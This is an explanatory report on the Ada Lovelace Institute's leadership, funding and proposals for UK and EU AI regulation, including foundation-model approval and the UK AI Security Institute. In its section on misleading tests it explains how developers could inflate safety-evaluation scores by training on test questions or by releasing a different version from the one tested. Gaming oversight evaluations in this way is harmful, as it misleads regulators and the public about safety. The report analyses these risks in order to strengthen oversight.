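# The Ada Lovelace Institute's associate directors and programme heads and their work on AI regulation

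## The institute, its directors and who has led its programmes

The Ada Lovelace Institute is an independent research institute in London that studies how data and artificial intelligence (AI) affect people and argues for laws and practices that would make both "work for people and society". The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that funds research on education, welfare and justice, set it up in 2018. It is named after the 19th-century mathematician whom many regard as one of the first computer scientists.

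The institute cannot make rules, inspect companies or fine anyone, and ministers do not have to act on its reports. It works by persuasion, and its *Strategy 2025-28* mentions policy advice, evidence and briefings as ways to get laws changed. Nuffield had established a similar body, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, in 1991. The council has no legal force either, but it has influenced policy in biology and medicine.

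Some terms recur in the institute's work on AI law. A foundation model is an AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks; EU law uses the related term "general-purpose AI model". The institute's staff often talk about the AI value chain, meaning the firms and bodies that build, adapt, sell and use an AI system. For example, one company may build a foundation model, a second may adapt it and a hospital may use the result. Model evaluation means testing a model to learn its capabilities, risks, behaviour or effects on society. The UK government's own body for testing advanced AI is the AI Security Institute (AISI). It was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, according to a note on *Why I joined AISI*, an essay by Irving, AISI's chief scientist.

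The UK government's March 2023 white paper proposed regulating AI through existing regulators and shared principles, without a new AI law. The EU AI Act, by contrast, sets duties for AI systems by level of risk, with separate rules for general-purpose models. Governments have also met at the AI Safety Summits, a series that began at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and continued under other names.

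### Money and the board

The Nuffield Foundation committed £5 million to the institute over five years, according to its *Sir Alan Wilson appointed Executive Chair of the Ada Lovelace Institute*. At the launch, the foundation asked the institute to convene "diverse voices", build evidence on how these technologies affect different groups, and promote ethical practice. Eight partners joined the project: three learned societies (the British Academy, the Royal Society and the Royal Statistical Society), two philanthropic funders (Luminate and the Wellcome Trust), the Alan Turing Institute, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, and techUK, the technology industry's trade association.

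The first grant, for five years from 2018, would have ended in about 2023, but the Nuffield Foundation has continued to fund the institute. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Research Assistant (Emerging Technology and Industry Practice)* (2026), a job advert from August 2026, still describes the institute as "funded and incubated by the Nuffield Foundation", and applicants deal with the foundation's HR team. Nuffield also appoints the director and the board. The institute claims independence from government and the technology industry, and it would be odd to read this as independence from Nuffield.

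Sir Alan Wilson, who was about to step down as chief executive of the Alan Turing Institute, became executive chair of the Ada Lovelace Institute on 3 September 2018. He had an 18-month development phase in which to recruit a director and a board, and the board would set the institute's strategy and remit (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2018). ITPro's *Ada Lovelace Institute appoints first board members* named the first four: the social entrepreneur Alex Dunn, Helen Margetts of the Oxford Internet Institute, the philosopher Huw Price, and Hetan Shah of the Royal Statistical Society. Wilson retired from the board in February 2020, and Shah filled in as chair until the computer scientist Dame Wendy Hall took over that May (University of Southampton, 2020).

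The current Oversight Board leads the institute's strategic development and is responsible for its long-term sustainability, according to the Edinburgh Futures Institute. Its members can also suggest research questions, but the director and associate directors run the research.

### Three directors

Carly Kind, a human rights lawyer and former legal director of the campaign group Privacy International, became the first director on 15 July 2019. According to the Nuffield Foundation's *Carly Kind appointed Director of the Ada Lovelace Institute*, she was to build an executive team and work out the research and policy priorities. The priorities in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Our Strategy 2019–2020* (2020) reflect its guiding belief that people should share fairly in the benefits of data and AI, and its fear that technologies designed without regard to social justice will go on creating imbalances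 of power. Kind also favoured the word "sociotechnical", meaning that a technology cannot be judged apart from the society using it. She used it when welcoming Hall as chair, in Research Live's *Dame Wendy Hall named chair of the Ada Lovelace Institute*, and the institute's staff still use it.

Francine Bennett, a data scientist who co-founded the firm Mastodon C and had been on the board since 2019, came next as interim director. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Francine Bennett to step in as Interim Director* (2023) announced on 8 March 2023 that she would cover Kind's maternity leave and continue the existing research agenda. She was in charge when the institute published its report *Regulating AI in the UK* in July 2023 and when ministers met at Bletchley Park. Kind left in February 2024 to become Australia's Privacy Commissioner, and the Nuffield Foundation's *Carly Kind will step down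 as Director of the Ada Lovelace Institute* announced that Bennett would stay on during the search for a successor.

The Ada Lovelace Institute (2024) announced Gaia Marcus as that successor on 2 April 2024. She started in June, and Bennett returned to the board. Marcus had worked mostly in the civil service, including as head of the National Data Strategy at the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport and, in her last government job, as deputy director in the data unit of the Department for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities. Before that she had worked on data for charities, including Parkinson's UK and the youth homelessness charity Centrepoint. She was still director in June 2026, when she was on the programme at London Tech Week.

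Her main statement of priorities is the 2025-28 strategy, which she introduced in September 2025. She kept the mission. What had changed, in her account, was the politics around it: "deregulatory headwinds worldwide", governments and very large companies that both believe they are in a race, and laws already agreed coming back up for debate. The strategy has four objectives:

- find out how AI affects people and what "AI in the public interest" would mean to them;
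- gather evidence on AI where it matters most to people, above all in public services;
- evaluate and inform the incentives for managing AI risks;
- examine ways to redistribute power and opportunity.

The third objective matters most for regulation and seems designed for a period in which new law may not arrive. Its principle is that, at each point in the value chain, whoever can best manage a risk should have the means and a credible incentive to do so. Staff will continue to advise on legislation in the UK, the EU and elsewhere. They will also study what investors, public buyers and the firms that check AI systems stand to gain from good risk management, and what society loses when risks are left unmanaged. The fourth objective is much more ambitious than advising on legislation. It takes Kind's earlier concern with power further into economics, with a promise to develop proposals for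 "alternative political economies for AI".

### What an associate director does

Associate directors are senior staff, below the director, who each run one research programme and manage its team. The institute calls these programmes research domains. The clearest description of the job is in the adverts for the associate director of emerging technology and industry practice, a post the institute has had trouble filling.

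The Ada Lovelace Institute's first advert for an *Associate Director, Emerging Technology and Industry Practice* closed on 28 April 2025. The post-holder reports to the director, manages four to eight researchers and sits in a senior leadership team of seven. The team sets the domain's agenda and workplan collectively. In a second advert, with a job description dated September 2025, the institute offered more latitude, promising "the freedom to set the direction" of the research. It also wanted someone able to answer technology companies' technical claims. The starting salary rose from £76,832 to £85,000. Both adverts describe experience with funders and fundraising as "highly desirable", so an associate director may have to help raise money.

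So an associate director has real influence over what the institute studies, within a strategy that the board and the director are responsible for. The adverts are less clear about who approves a public position on, for example, a government bill. But the duties they list include making sure that proposals for AI regulation reflect the domain's research, so advocacy is part of the job.

### Who has held the posts

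Imogen Parker worked on the institute before it existed, while she was head of Nuffield's programmes on justice, rights and digital society. She was "strategic lead" for the new body, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Imogen Parker*, and then became its head of policy. Her later title refers to public and social policy in Revolving Doors' *Imogen Parker*, a page from a charity where she was a trustee, but to society, justice and public services on the Ada Lovelace Institute's own staff page. An October 2025 advert, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Public Services Research Lead* (2025), mentions an associate director for "social and economic policy". This looks like the same post under a third name, though the advert does not identify the holder.

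Reema Patel joined Nuffield in 2018 as part of the founding team. According to response-ability.tech's *Reema Patel*, she was head of public engagement, ran the institute's public deliberation research and led its work on *Rethinking Data*. She had previously led a citizens' council on the economy whose work influenced the Bank of England's public engagement strategy. She later became an associate director, and the Ada Lovelace Institute now lists her as a former associate director.

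Octavia Field Reid has since taken over public participation and research practice, which covers how the institute designs and evaluates its own studies. She appears to have previously used the name Octavia Reeve. The institute's profile uses only her first name, but it lists a piece from 2020 alongside the recent *Public voices in AI*, which suggests that she changed her surname.

Andrew Strait developed and applied content moderation rules as a legal operations specialist at Google, then managed internal AI ethics initiatives at DeepMind before joining the Ada Lovelace Institute, where he ran emerging technology and industry practice. He reportedly left for AISI in March 2025. There is better evidence that his post was vacant. After the two adverts of 2025, the job board Jobijoba listed it again on 12 January, as *Associate director, emerging technology & industry practice*, and on 2 February,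 evidently in 2026. These may be recycled listings, but the institute does not seem to have announced a successor. The team was still active in August 2026, when it was recruiting a research assistant to work under a senior researcher.

Michael Birtwistle is associate director for law and policy, and his current position is the easiest to confirm. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, he previously led the regulatory workstream at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, and wrote its *AI Barometer*. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quoted him as associate director in February 2025, expressing disappointment at the new name. He had the same title on 7 October 2026, when Breese (2026) interviewed him in *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*.

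Policy leads rank below the associate directors and follow particular governments or subjects. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, Matt Davies was UK public policy lead and has since become economic and social policy lead in the society, justice and public services domain. Connor Dunlop was European public policy lead in Brussels around the turn of 2024, when the European AI Fund interviewed him for *Interview with Connor Dunlop from the Ada Lovelace Institute*. The institute advertised a Brussels policy post in August 2025 and does not appear to have announced who got it.

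| Person | Post | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Carly Kind | Director | 15 July 2019 to February 2024, with leave from 2023 |
| Francine Bennett | Interim director | Named March 2023; served until June 2024 |
| Gaia Marcus | Director | From June 2024; in post June 2026 |
| Imogen Parker | Head of policy; later associate director, society, justice and public services | From the early years; position in late 2026 unconfirmed |
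| Reema Patel | Head of public engagement; later associate director | Founding team, 2018; has left, date unknown |
| Andrew Strait | Associate director, emerging technology and industry practice | Reportedly until March 2025 |
| No successor announced | Associate director, emerging technology and industry practice | Advertised April and September 2025, and apparently early 2026 |
| Michael Birtwistle | Associate director, law and policy | In post February 2025 and October 2026 |
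| Octavia Field Reid | Associate director, public participation and research practice | Listed as current; start date unknown |
| Matt Davies | UK public policy lead; later economic and social policy lead | Listed as current in the second post; dates unknown |
| Connor Dunlop | European public policy lead | In post around the turn of 2024; end date unknown |

### Moves between industry, government and the institute

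People move fairly often between the institute and the bodies it studies. Birtwistle and Marcus came from government, and Kind left to become a regulator. Davies worked for the Labour Party before it took office in 2024, including as an adviser to members of the shadow cabinet. Strait worked at two AI companies before joining the institute, which examines such companies, and has since reportedly moved to the state body that tests advanced AI. His staff page still features a May 2024 piece on how that body should fit into wider UK governance.

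The board has industry links too. According to the Centre for Technomoral Futures' *Professor Shannon Vallor appointed to Oversight Board of the Ada Lovelace Institute*, Nuffield appointed Vallor, a philosopher of technology, alongside Ali Shah, who leads responsible AI work at the consultancy Accenture, and Shakir Mohamed, a research director at Google DeepMind. Mohamed works for a leading AI developer while helping to steer an institute whose strategy lists "extreme concentration of market power" among its obstacles.

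None of this seems to have drawn published criticism. In its 2025-28 strategy, the institute promises to work "without external influence or obligations" and to be open about relationships and funding. The promise itself proves little, but the strategy's content is better evidence of independence, because a board captured by the large developers would be unlikely to choose to spend three years on dispersing their power. Former colleagues and shared assumptions can still influence research in subtler ways that a strategy document would not reveal.

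## Proposals for UK and EU AI law, 2018 to early 2024

In 2021 the UK government had an AI strategy but had not settled how to regulate AI. Its Office for AI had promised a white paper for early 2022. Harry Farmer and Imogen Parker wrote *Regulate to innovate* (2021) to influence that paper before civil servants had written it. Farmer was the main author and Parker a contributing author. They drew on the work of an expert panel convened by the institute, including two workshops in April and May 2021 with academics, civil servants, regulators and civil society groups.

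Farmer and Parker distinguish tools partly by timing. An ex ante rule, such as a test that a company must pass before selling a product, applies before any harm happens. An ex post rule provides a remedy afterwards, such as compensation. They also separate regulation, meaning binding government rules, from softer "governance" such as norms and voluntary codes. Finance, medicine and product safety all had techniques worth borrowing, but Farmer and Parker thought no existing framework would cover all of AI. Some problems, such as working out who caused a harm, come up wherever people use AI, while others depend heavily on the industry.

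They proposed a hybrid system in which a central body in government would oversee new statutory rules for AI in every sector, and each regulator would then write a code of practice for its own sector. They also asked for more money for regulators, a review of regulators' powers, formal ways for regulators to share staff and intelligence, and legal protection for the journalists, whistleblowers and outside auditors who expose faulty systems.

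The white paper was published in March 2023, more than a year late. The government had adopted the idea of central functions, but its principles for AI had no legal force. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), Matt Davies lists "domain-neutral statutory rules" among the earlier recommendations that the government had adopted. This is hard to reconcile with his observation, a few pages later, that regulators would have no legal obligation to take the principles into account.

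### The EU AI Act: four problems and four solutions

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and the institute commissioned a legal opinion on it from Lilian Edwards, a professor of internet law. Edwards (2022), in *Expert opinion*, called the proposal an excellent starting point and then identified four problems, each with a solution:

- The draft treated AI like a dishwasher or a toy, with one manufacturer who knows best how to make it safe. In practice AI systems pass through many firms and change with each new use. Edwards wanted developers of general-purpose AI to share responsibility with the firms that deploy it. Those firms would have a right to see training or testing data when they put the AI to a high-risk use.
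- People affected by AI had no rights under the draft and almost no role. Edwards wanted them to have a say when companies certify high-risk systems, and to be able to complain about any AI system, with an EU AI ombudsman to collect and pursue complaints.
- The draft sorted systems into risk levels by fixed lists, without criteria that a court could review. EU governments had added insurance systems, for example, but not emotion recognition. Edwards proposed explicit criteria.
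- Companies did not have to assess how every AI system would affect fundamental rights. Edwards favoured an assessment before release that would cover groups and the environment as well as individuals, with outside scrutiny of companies' own certificates.

The Commission could reasonably defend its lists on the grounds that a company can look up whether its product is on one, whereas a company applying criteria would judge its own risk and be tempted to conclude that it is low. Edwards proposed that third parties check the judgement, but she accepted that this would add cost and delay. She recommended impact assessments "with some hesitancy" and thought it probably too late to rebuild the Act around them. The institute was less tentative. Its companion briefing, *People, risk and the unique requirements of AI* (2022), published the same day, made 18 recommendations for EU policymakers. Its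 press release called for the Act to recognise "affected persons" and give them rights to complain and take collective action.

### Who answers for a flaw in a model

General-purpose AI made the first problem worse. EU product law assumes that a product has an intended purpose, but a model that can translate a letter or screen a job applicant has no single purpose. In *The value chain of general-purpose AI*, published on the institute's blog, Küspert, Moës and Dunlop (2023) explained how control depends on the way a developer releases its model. If the developer publishes the model for download, other firms can inspect and alter it, and the developer can no longer control what they do. If the developer offers it through an application programming interface (API), the model stays on the developer's servers, and customers send in text and receive an answer. The developer can then watch for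 misuse and cut off access, but customers may be unable to evaluate or retrain the model. Küspert, Moës and Dunlop wanted the same quality and reliability requirements for both routes, since different rules would distort the market.

In *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, a paper for the institute, Brown (2023) suggested four considerations for dividing up duties: what information each firm can provide, who has an incentive to deal with a risk, who can do so most effectively, and what contracts can settle. One of his cases concerns recruitment.

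Suppose a small company sells software that ranks job applicants. The software sends each CV through an API to a model that a much larger developer built. Because of a bias in the training data, the model gives lower scores to people with career breaks, so employers who use the software reject a disproportionate number of women.

The small company could discover this by submitting pairs of CVs that are identical except for the career break and comparing the scores. But it could not trace the bias to its source or remove it from the model. Brown would therefore place a duty to check for bias on the model's developer, and similar duties on the recruitment company as it adapts the model. Starting with the developer is practical because an error in a foundation model can spread to hundreds of products, and one repair can fix them all. But Brown goes too far in suggesting that only the developer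 can assess the model for bias. A customer can test the answers it gets, and the developer may never have thought about career breaks.

The company would also need documentation from the developer and a way to report faults back. Employers are closest to the applicants, so it makes sense for them to have a person review the rankings. Contracts could in theory settle all of this, but Brown points out that small firms have little power to negotiate with large suppliers.

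Some organisations did not want duties on model developers. Google told the Commission that general-purpose systems were not in themselves high-risk, and Microsoft argued that regulation would hurt start-ups and small firms, although the European Digital SME Alliance disagreed. CEPS (2022), a Brussels think tank, preferred "soft commitments" for model developers. It also wanted the Act to discourage API access for high-risk uses, so that companies would not sell systems they could not fully observe. This would solve the recruitment company's problem, but it might also leave the company without a product.

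### The EU AI Act as adopted

The EU's position on general-purpose AI changed considerably during the negotiations. An early draft from the Council, which represents national governments, removed liability from the upstream developer altogether, and Edwards objected that this let off Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Later in 2022 the Council proposed some duties but left the details to secondary legislation. In May 2023 the European Parliament went further and proposed direct duties on foundation model developers to manage risks, govern their data and test their models. The Ada Lovelace Institute updated its recommendations for the final talks in *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023), and negotiators reached a deal that December.

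Under the Act adopted in 2024, the recruitment company in the example is the "provider" of a high-risk system and must manage the system's risks, test its accuracy and document it. The employer is a "deployer" and must, among other things, arrange human oversight. The model developer must give technical documentation to companies that build on its model. According to CERRE (2025), another Brussels think tank, a firm that supplies components for a high-risk system must also sign a written agreement on the information and help it will give. Open-source suppliers are exempt from this duty unless they supply a general-purpose model.

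So the small company gets help that the 2021 draft would not have guaranteed, but it still carries the main legal duty for a bias it cannot remove. The Act places heavier duties, including model evaluation, on developers of the most powerful models, but it identifies those models largely by the computing power used to train them. CERRE doubts that computing power is a sufficient measure of risk, or even a necessary one. The division of duties is also open to argument. Two years after the Act was adopted, Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, was still working out how to divide them among model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers.

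The institute's other requests had mixed results. Legislators replaced the confusing term "user" with "deployer", as Edwards and others had suggested. Anyone can complain to a national market surveillance authority, but there is no EU AI ombudsman. Public bodies and some private firms must assess how certain high-risk systems affect fundamental rights before using them, a much narrower requirement than assessing every system. Legislators kept the lists of high-risk uses. Many civil society groups had lobbied on the same points, so the institute deserves only part of the credit for the changes.

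Connor Dunlop, who led the institute's work in Brussels, welcomed an Advisory Forum through which outside groups could advise the EU's new AI Office. But he told the European AI Fund that the planned code of practice for general-purpose models looked voluntary and industry-led, and he wanted secondary legislation to make its results binding. He also wanted the EU to resume work on a separate AI Liability Directive, because people harmed by AI could still struggle to prove their case.

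### The case for the 2023 white paper

In its white paper, the UK government instead gave existing regulators five principles to apply: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and people's ability to contest decisions and obtain redress. Teams in central government would monitor risks and support the regulators. The principles would not be law at first, but ministers said they would consider a duty on regulators to "have regard" to them.

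There is a strong case for this approach. Regulators could begin work without waiting for Parliament, whereas the EU was still negotiating two years after the Commission's proposal. Ministers can also revise principles more easily than a statute. The Commission drafted its Act before ChatGPT existed, so legislators had to fit general-purpose models into a text designed for single-purpose products. Most importantly, a regulator that already supervises banks or medicines knows what a harmful decision looks like in its own field. Edwards herself made the best argument for this when she wrote that nobody could evaluate the whole risk of a general-purpose system in the abstract.

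Early reactions to the paper were nonetheless critical. In *UK's 'pro-innovation approach' to AI regulation won't do*, Sanchez-Graells (2023) mentioned the institute, the Public Law Project and the Royal Statistical Society among those who found it not ambitious enough.

### Three tests for the UK's plans

The institute published its full reply, *Regulating AI in the UK*, in July 2023. Davies wrote it with "substantive contributions" from Michael Birtwistle and Octavia Reeve (apparently now Field Reid). They accepted the government's basic design and asked whether it would work. Their evidence included two roundtables, whose participants ranged from DeepMind to the Trades Union Congress, and a national survey in which 62% of people said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI. They grouped their 18 recommendations under three tests.

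Coverage means whether the principles would apply to the whole economy. The institute asked the law firm AWO to judge how well the law would protect people in three imaginary cases. AWO assumed the government would get its proposals through, including a bill to loosen data protection law.

| Question | AI manages shifts at work | AI analyses biometric data for a mortgage | AI chatbot advises benefits claimants |
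|---|---|---|---|
| Must the organisation meet legal requirements in advance? | Limited | Medium | Low |
| Would a regulator prevent the harm? | Unlikely | Medium | Very unlikely |
| Could the person discover and prove the harm? | Low to medium | Poor | Poor |
| Is there a legal right to redress? | Medium | Good | Medium |
| Is it practical to use that right? | Impractical | Practical | Practical |

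These are lawyers' judgements on cases that the institute chose, but the pattern is plausible. The mortgage applicant has the best protection, thanks to a strong financial regulator and a free ombudsman, which supports the white paper's case for relying on regulators who know their sectors. But recruitment, much of policing and education, and the administration of tax and benefits have no equivalent. People in those areas depend on the data protection and equality regulators, which cover the entire economy with limited money and powers.

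Davies therefore asked the government to explain who would apply the principles in these areas and to explore an AI ombudsman, starting with a pilot. Regulators have to balance competing interests, but the ombudsman would take the individual's side. It would try to resolve complaints, direct people to the right regulator when it could not, and tell the government what kinds of harm were occurring. The idea seems sensible and fairly cheap, but an ombudsman could not help people who don't know they have grounds to complain. In AWO's mortgage case, for example, the applicant would have good means of redress but would struggle to find out that anything had gone wrong.

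Capability means whether regulators have the powers and money to do their job. The central recommendation on capability is a statutory duty on regulators to have regard to the principles. (The executive summary says "legislators", evidently by mistake.) Without this duty, a regulator might have to set the principles aside whenever they seemed to conflict with its existing legal duties, as some regulators had already warned the government. Davies saw that the duty alone would also be weak, because a regulator could satisfy it by stating that it had considered the principles. He wanted regulators to report their progress to Parliament against set measures and publish data that outsiders could check.

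The duty alone would not help regulators reach model developers, since many regulators can act only when a product is in use or on sale. Davies asked the government to explore common powers for regulators, including ex ante powers over developers, and to clarify who is liable for harm along the value chain. He also saw a national interest at stake, because British firms tend to build on other companies' models, so a system that pushes legal risk down the chain would push much of it onto the UK. He pointed out that regulators in fields such as nuclear power and aviation receive tens of millions of pounds a year or more in funding.

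Urgency concerns whether protection would arrive in time. The government expected the first version of its framework in mid-2024, by which time foundation models would already be part of everyday products. Davies wanted ministers to set aside parliamentary time for a law on these models and to require their developers to notify the government of large training runs and disclose information on training data, internal audits and supply chains. He was willing to start with voluntary agreements, which would be quicker, provided binding rules followed.

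### The government's response in February 2024

The government replied to its white paper consultation in February 2024. On 7 February, the Ada Lovelace Institute (2024) published a comment by Birtwistle, who called the government's approach "all eyes, no hands" because ministers could now watch for AI risks but had neither the powers nor the resources to prevent them. His comment touches on about half of the institute's recommendations. By his account of the government's decisions, those recommendations divide roughly as follows.

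| Result | Recommendation | Government's position |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Build the government's own understanding of AI | Set up a central AI risk function and the AI Safety Institute |
| Accepted | Support standards and other non-regulatory tools | Developed standards on algorithmic transparency and AI management |
| Partly accepted | Greatly increase regulators' funding | Offered £10 million |
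| Partly accepted | Prepare legislation on foundation models | Open to a law, but only after further conditions were met |
| Refused for the time being | Statutory duty and stronger powers for regulators | No binding legislation |
| Refused for the time being | Mandatory reporting by foundation model developers | Continued to rely on voluntary cooperation |
| Refused | Say who applies the principles where there is no dedicated regulator | Proposed no action |
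| Refused | Rethink the data protection bill | Continued with it |

Birtwistle did not mention the ombudsman, but the government had evidently not taken up the idea, since it proposed nothing for the unregulated areas. Ministers also agreed to little of what the institute asked for in binding rules on themselves or the companies. The two acceptances are limited evidence of the institute's influence, because ministers had announced the central functions and a £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce before Davies's report came out. The institute was partly encouraging them to continue.

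Birtwistle compared the £10 million with the "hundreds of millions" a year that he said the country spends on safety in other critical industries. His benchmark is higher than the July report's tens of millions, perhaps because he was adding several industries together. £10 million divided among the UK's regulators is small by either benchmark.

Ministers could fairly say that it was better to learn more before passing a law, since the EU had needed to rewrite much of its own draft. Birtwistle objected to the delay because a bill would probably take a year or longer to become law, and ChatGPT had gone from niche research to mass use in about that time. He did not want the government to wait for companies to stop cooperating, or for another scandal like the Post Office's, in which hundreds of branch managers were convicted on evidence from faulty accounting software.

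## Foundation models and the AI Safety Summits, 2023 to 2026

The UK government put off an AI law at home but wanted to lead on AI safety abroad. In November 2023 it brought governments, AI companies and civil society groups to Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit. Staff at the Ada Lovelace Institute expected agreement to be difficult. They suggested how ministers could improve the summit's chances of success in a blog post listed on the institute's *The future of regulation* page.

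Part of the difficulty was that "AI safety" had no settled meaning. According to a later essay, *Safety first* (2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted it to cover the full range of harms that AI systems cause, from a single misuse or failure to damage across society. The institute also wanted people to be able to challenge a harm and obtain redress. If safety means only preventing catastrophes, government officials can concentrate on a few powerful models, but if it also covers a benefits office that wrongly refuses a claim on a chatbot's advice, someone has to examine thousands of ordinary uses.

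After the Bletchley summit, civil society groups that had attended urged governments to prioritise regulating well-established harms, and the institute published their communiqué on its website. It is not clear who represented the institute there.

In a paper the following month, the Institute's Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop listed extreme risks such as biological threats and large-scale cybercrime alongside misinformation, poor labour practices and the market power of a few developers. They also cited a warning from the AI developer Anthropic that some biological risks could arrive within two or three years.

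The government argued for a narrower focus in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). It said that companies were learning to build powerful systems faster than they were learning to make them safe. Companies did most of the testing of the most advanced models themselves, and outsiders could not verify the results. Only governments could test for some national security risks, because the tests required very sensitive knowledge. AISI would therefore concentrate on the most advanced AI and try to "minimise surprise". It would also study bias and other social harms, drawing on work by existing bodies, including the Ada Lovelace Institute.

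This is a good argument for what a small new organisation should do first, but it is weaker as a plan for AI safety as a whole, because ministers were leaving the remaining harms to regulators that often lacked the money and powers to deal with them.

The summit ended with the Bletchley Declaration, a political commitment to identify risks together. Rachovitsa says in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* that it had 29 signatories, including China. Dunlop told the European AI Fund that he welcomed the declaration's acknowledgement that AI was already causing harm, but he wanted governments to enforce existing equality and intellectual property law and add new protections. He also welcomed AISI, but wanted to see how much access developers would give it and whether its findings would reach other regulators.

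### A medical regulator as a model

*Safe before sale* (2023), by Stein and Dunlop, is the Ada Lovelace Institute's most detailed proposal for foundation models. They reviewed the literature and interviewed 20 experts to find out what AI regulators could learn from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines and medical devices. The FDA's budget in 2023 was about $8 billion, roughly half of it from fees on the companies it oversees.

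Stein and Dunlop mostly compared AI to Class III medical software, the FDA's highest-risk category, rather than to drugs, the more familiar comparison. They imagined software that finds a vein in an image of a patient's arm and guides a robot to take blood. The FDA process has five steps, each with a rough counterpart in their recommendations for AI.

| FDA step | The blood-taking software | Closest proposal for foundation models |
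|---|---|---|
| Discovery and development | Developer settles the risk category and documents its data and algorithms | Developer notifies the regulator of large training runs and documents the training data |
| Pre-clinical research | Not usually needed for this kind of software | Developer evaluates capabilities and assesses risks at the training stage |
| Clinical research | FDA approves the trial design; developer runs trials in 15 facilities with 50 patients each, aiming for 98% accuracy | Outside auditors examine the model; regulator considers trials in real-world conditions |
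| FDA review | FDA approves the software or asks for more evidence | Regulator approves the model before release, with a second approval for high-risk applications |
| Monitoring after sale | FDA watches for harmful events | Companies report incidents and near misses, and must restrict or withdraw harmful models |

Some of these steps end in an "approval gate", a point that a product cannot pass until the regulator has enough evidence of safety and effectiveness. The gate puts the burden of proof on the developer. Suppose AISI suspected that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the company disagreed. Under the voluntary arrangements agreed around the Bletchley summit, the company could release the model anyway. With an approval gate, the company could not release it until the doubt was resolved, so it would have a strong reason to share its evidence.

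The comparison is weakest where the regulator must decide how much evidence is enough. Everyone agrees on what the blood-taking software should do, so the FDA and the developer can set a target such as 98% accuracy. Foundation models have no single task and therefore no obvious target. Stein and Dunlop acknowledged that nobody yet understood where many of these models' risks begin or how they spread.

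They also acknowledged the FDA's faults. A clinical trial can cost tens of millions of dollars, which favours large companies. About a quarter of the members of FDA advisory committees had conflicts of interest over a five-year period, and the consultancy McKinsey advised the agency on opioid policy while opioid makers were paying it to help sell their drugs. The FDA also allows some devices onto the market because they resemble an approved product, and over several generations devices can become very different from the original. AI developers update their models constantly, so an AI regulator that allowed this shortcut would probably have the same problem sooner.

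Stein and Dunlop proposed starting with light approval requirements and strong transparency, then introducing fixed thresholds once regulators had agreed on reliable tests. Regulators would learn from each application, as the FDA had. But the FDA gained much of its power after products had seriously hurt people, and they wanted governments to act sooner with AI.

The AI Now Institute (2024), an American research organisation, was more doubtful about FDA-style approval for foundation models. It thought this kind of approval suited finished applications, because an evaluator can check a product against a known use. For foundation models, it considered identifying every possible harm in advance "potentially intractable". It suggested that the rules for systemic risk in finance might be a better guide, and that developers should at least have to document their models and training data.

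Stein and Dunlop would have replied that a harmful capability may already have spread through hundreds of products by the time anyone checks an application. This argument is especially persuasive for models that developers publish for download, since nobody can recall every copy. But it justifies only a fairly narrow approval requirement. A regulator could plausibly test a model for a few severe dangers that don't depend much on context, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, but it could not certify the model as safe for every school, bank and hospital. Stein and Dunlop's two layers of approval partly follow this division, although their paper covers so many risks that the first layer could become very demanding.

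They also wanted affected people to take part in decisions. FDA advisory committees can include patients, though only scientifically qualified members may vote when the committee makes the decision. *Going public*, a report the Ada Lovelace Institute published on 12 December 2023, had examined participation in commercial AI labs. Dunlop gave the example of "alignment assemblies", which used public opinion to inform criteria for releasing models. OpenAI and Anthropic had taken part in them. He thought the experiments valuable but wanted formal arrangements overseen by a regulator, because otherwise a company could choose the questions and ignore the answers.

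### Why tests can mislead

In May 2024, six months after the Bletchley summit and a few days before the next one in Seoul, the institute's *Safety first?* examined AISI's approach. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* credits its argument to Matt Davies, Andrew Strait and Michael Birtwistle. They thought the approach was failing to provide proper assurance that AI systems were safe, partly because of the tests and partly because of the law.

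A developer can distort a test by training its model on the test's questions. Suppose a model normally refuses 60% of dangerous requests, and a test contains 1,000 of them. If the developer has trained the model to refuse 300 of these, it will refuse those 300 and about 420 of the other 700. Its score will be about 72%, although it is no safer when someone makes a new dangerous request. A developer can also choose tests on which its model does well.

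Even an honest test may not show whether a model is safe in use. Developers and their customers keep changing models, and a small change can remove a safety feature. Davies, Strait and Birtwistle warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which AISI tests one version and the public uses another. Safety also depends on the setting. For example, a test of GPT-4 reveals little about whether an app built on it will mislead an anxious patient, because that also depends on the app's design and how the patient reacts.

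AISI had little power to overcome these problems. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had promised it access to their latest models before release, but by May 2024, according to press reports cited in the essay, three of the four major developers had failed to provide it. Even with access, testers usually sent prompts through an API and could not inspect the training data. Davies, Strait and Birtwistle wanted Parliament to give AISI and other regulators powers to:

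- obtain models, training data and documentation, including information on the supply chain;
- block the release of models or products that appear too dangerous;
- remove unsafe products from the market.

They suggested that Britain could make access a condition of doing business in its market of nearly 70 million people. AISI would also work with regulators in each sector to test products in use. They expected an effective system to cost more than £100 million a year and thought the industry might have to pay some of it.

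AISI had never promised the assurance they found missing. Under its founding paper, it would not declare any system "safe" or take responsibility for release decisions. The government had also admitted that tests might not reveal the limits of a model's capabilities or prove that its safeguards worked. The criticism is therefore rather harsh on AISI's staff, who were doing roughly the job ministers had given them. It is much fairer as a criticism of the ministers, who had made testing central to their policy on advanced AI without giving anyone the job of deciding whether a model was safe enough to release.

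### How useful are evaluations?

Some of the evidence came from research that the Ada Lovelace Institute published two months later as *Under the radar* (2024). Between January and April 2024, its researchers interviewed 16 experts from model developers, testing companies, universities and civil society, and reviewed the literature. The interviews can reveal problems that insiders recognise, but 16 are too few to show how common those problems are.

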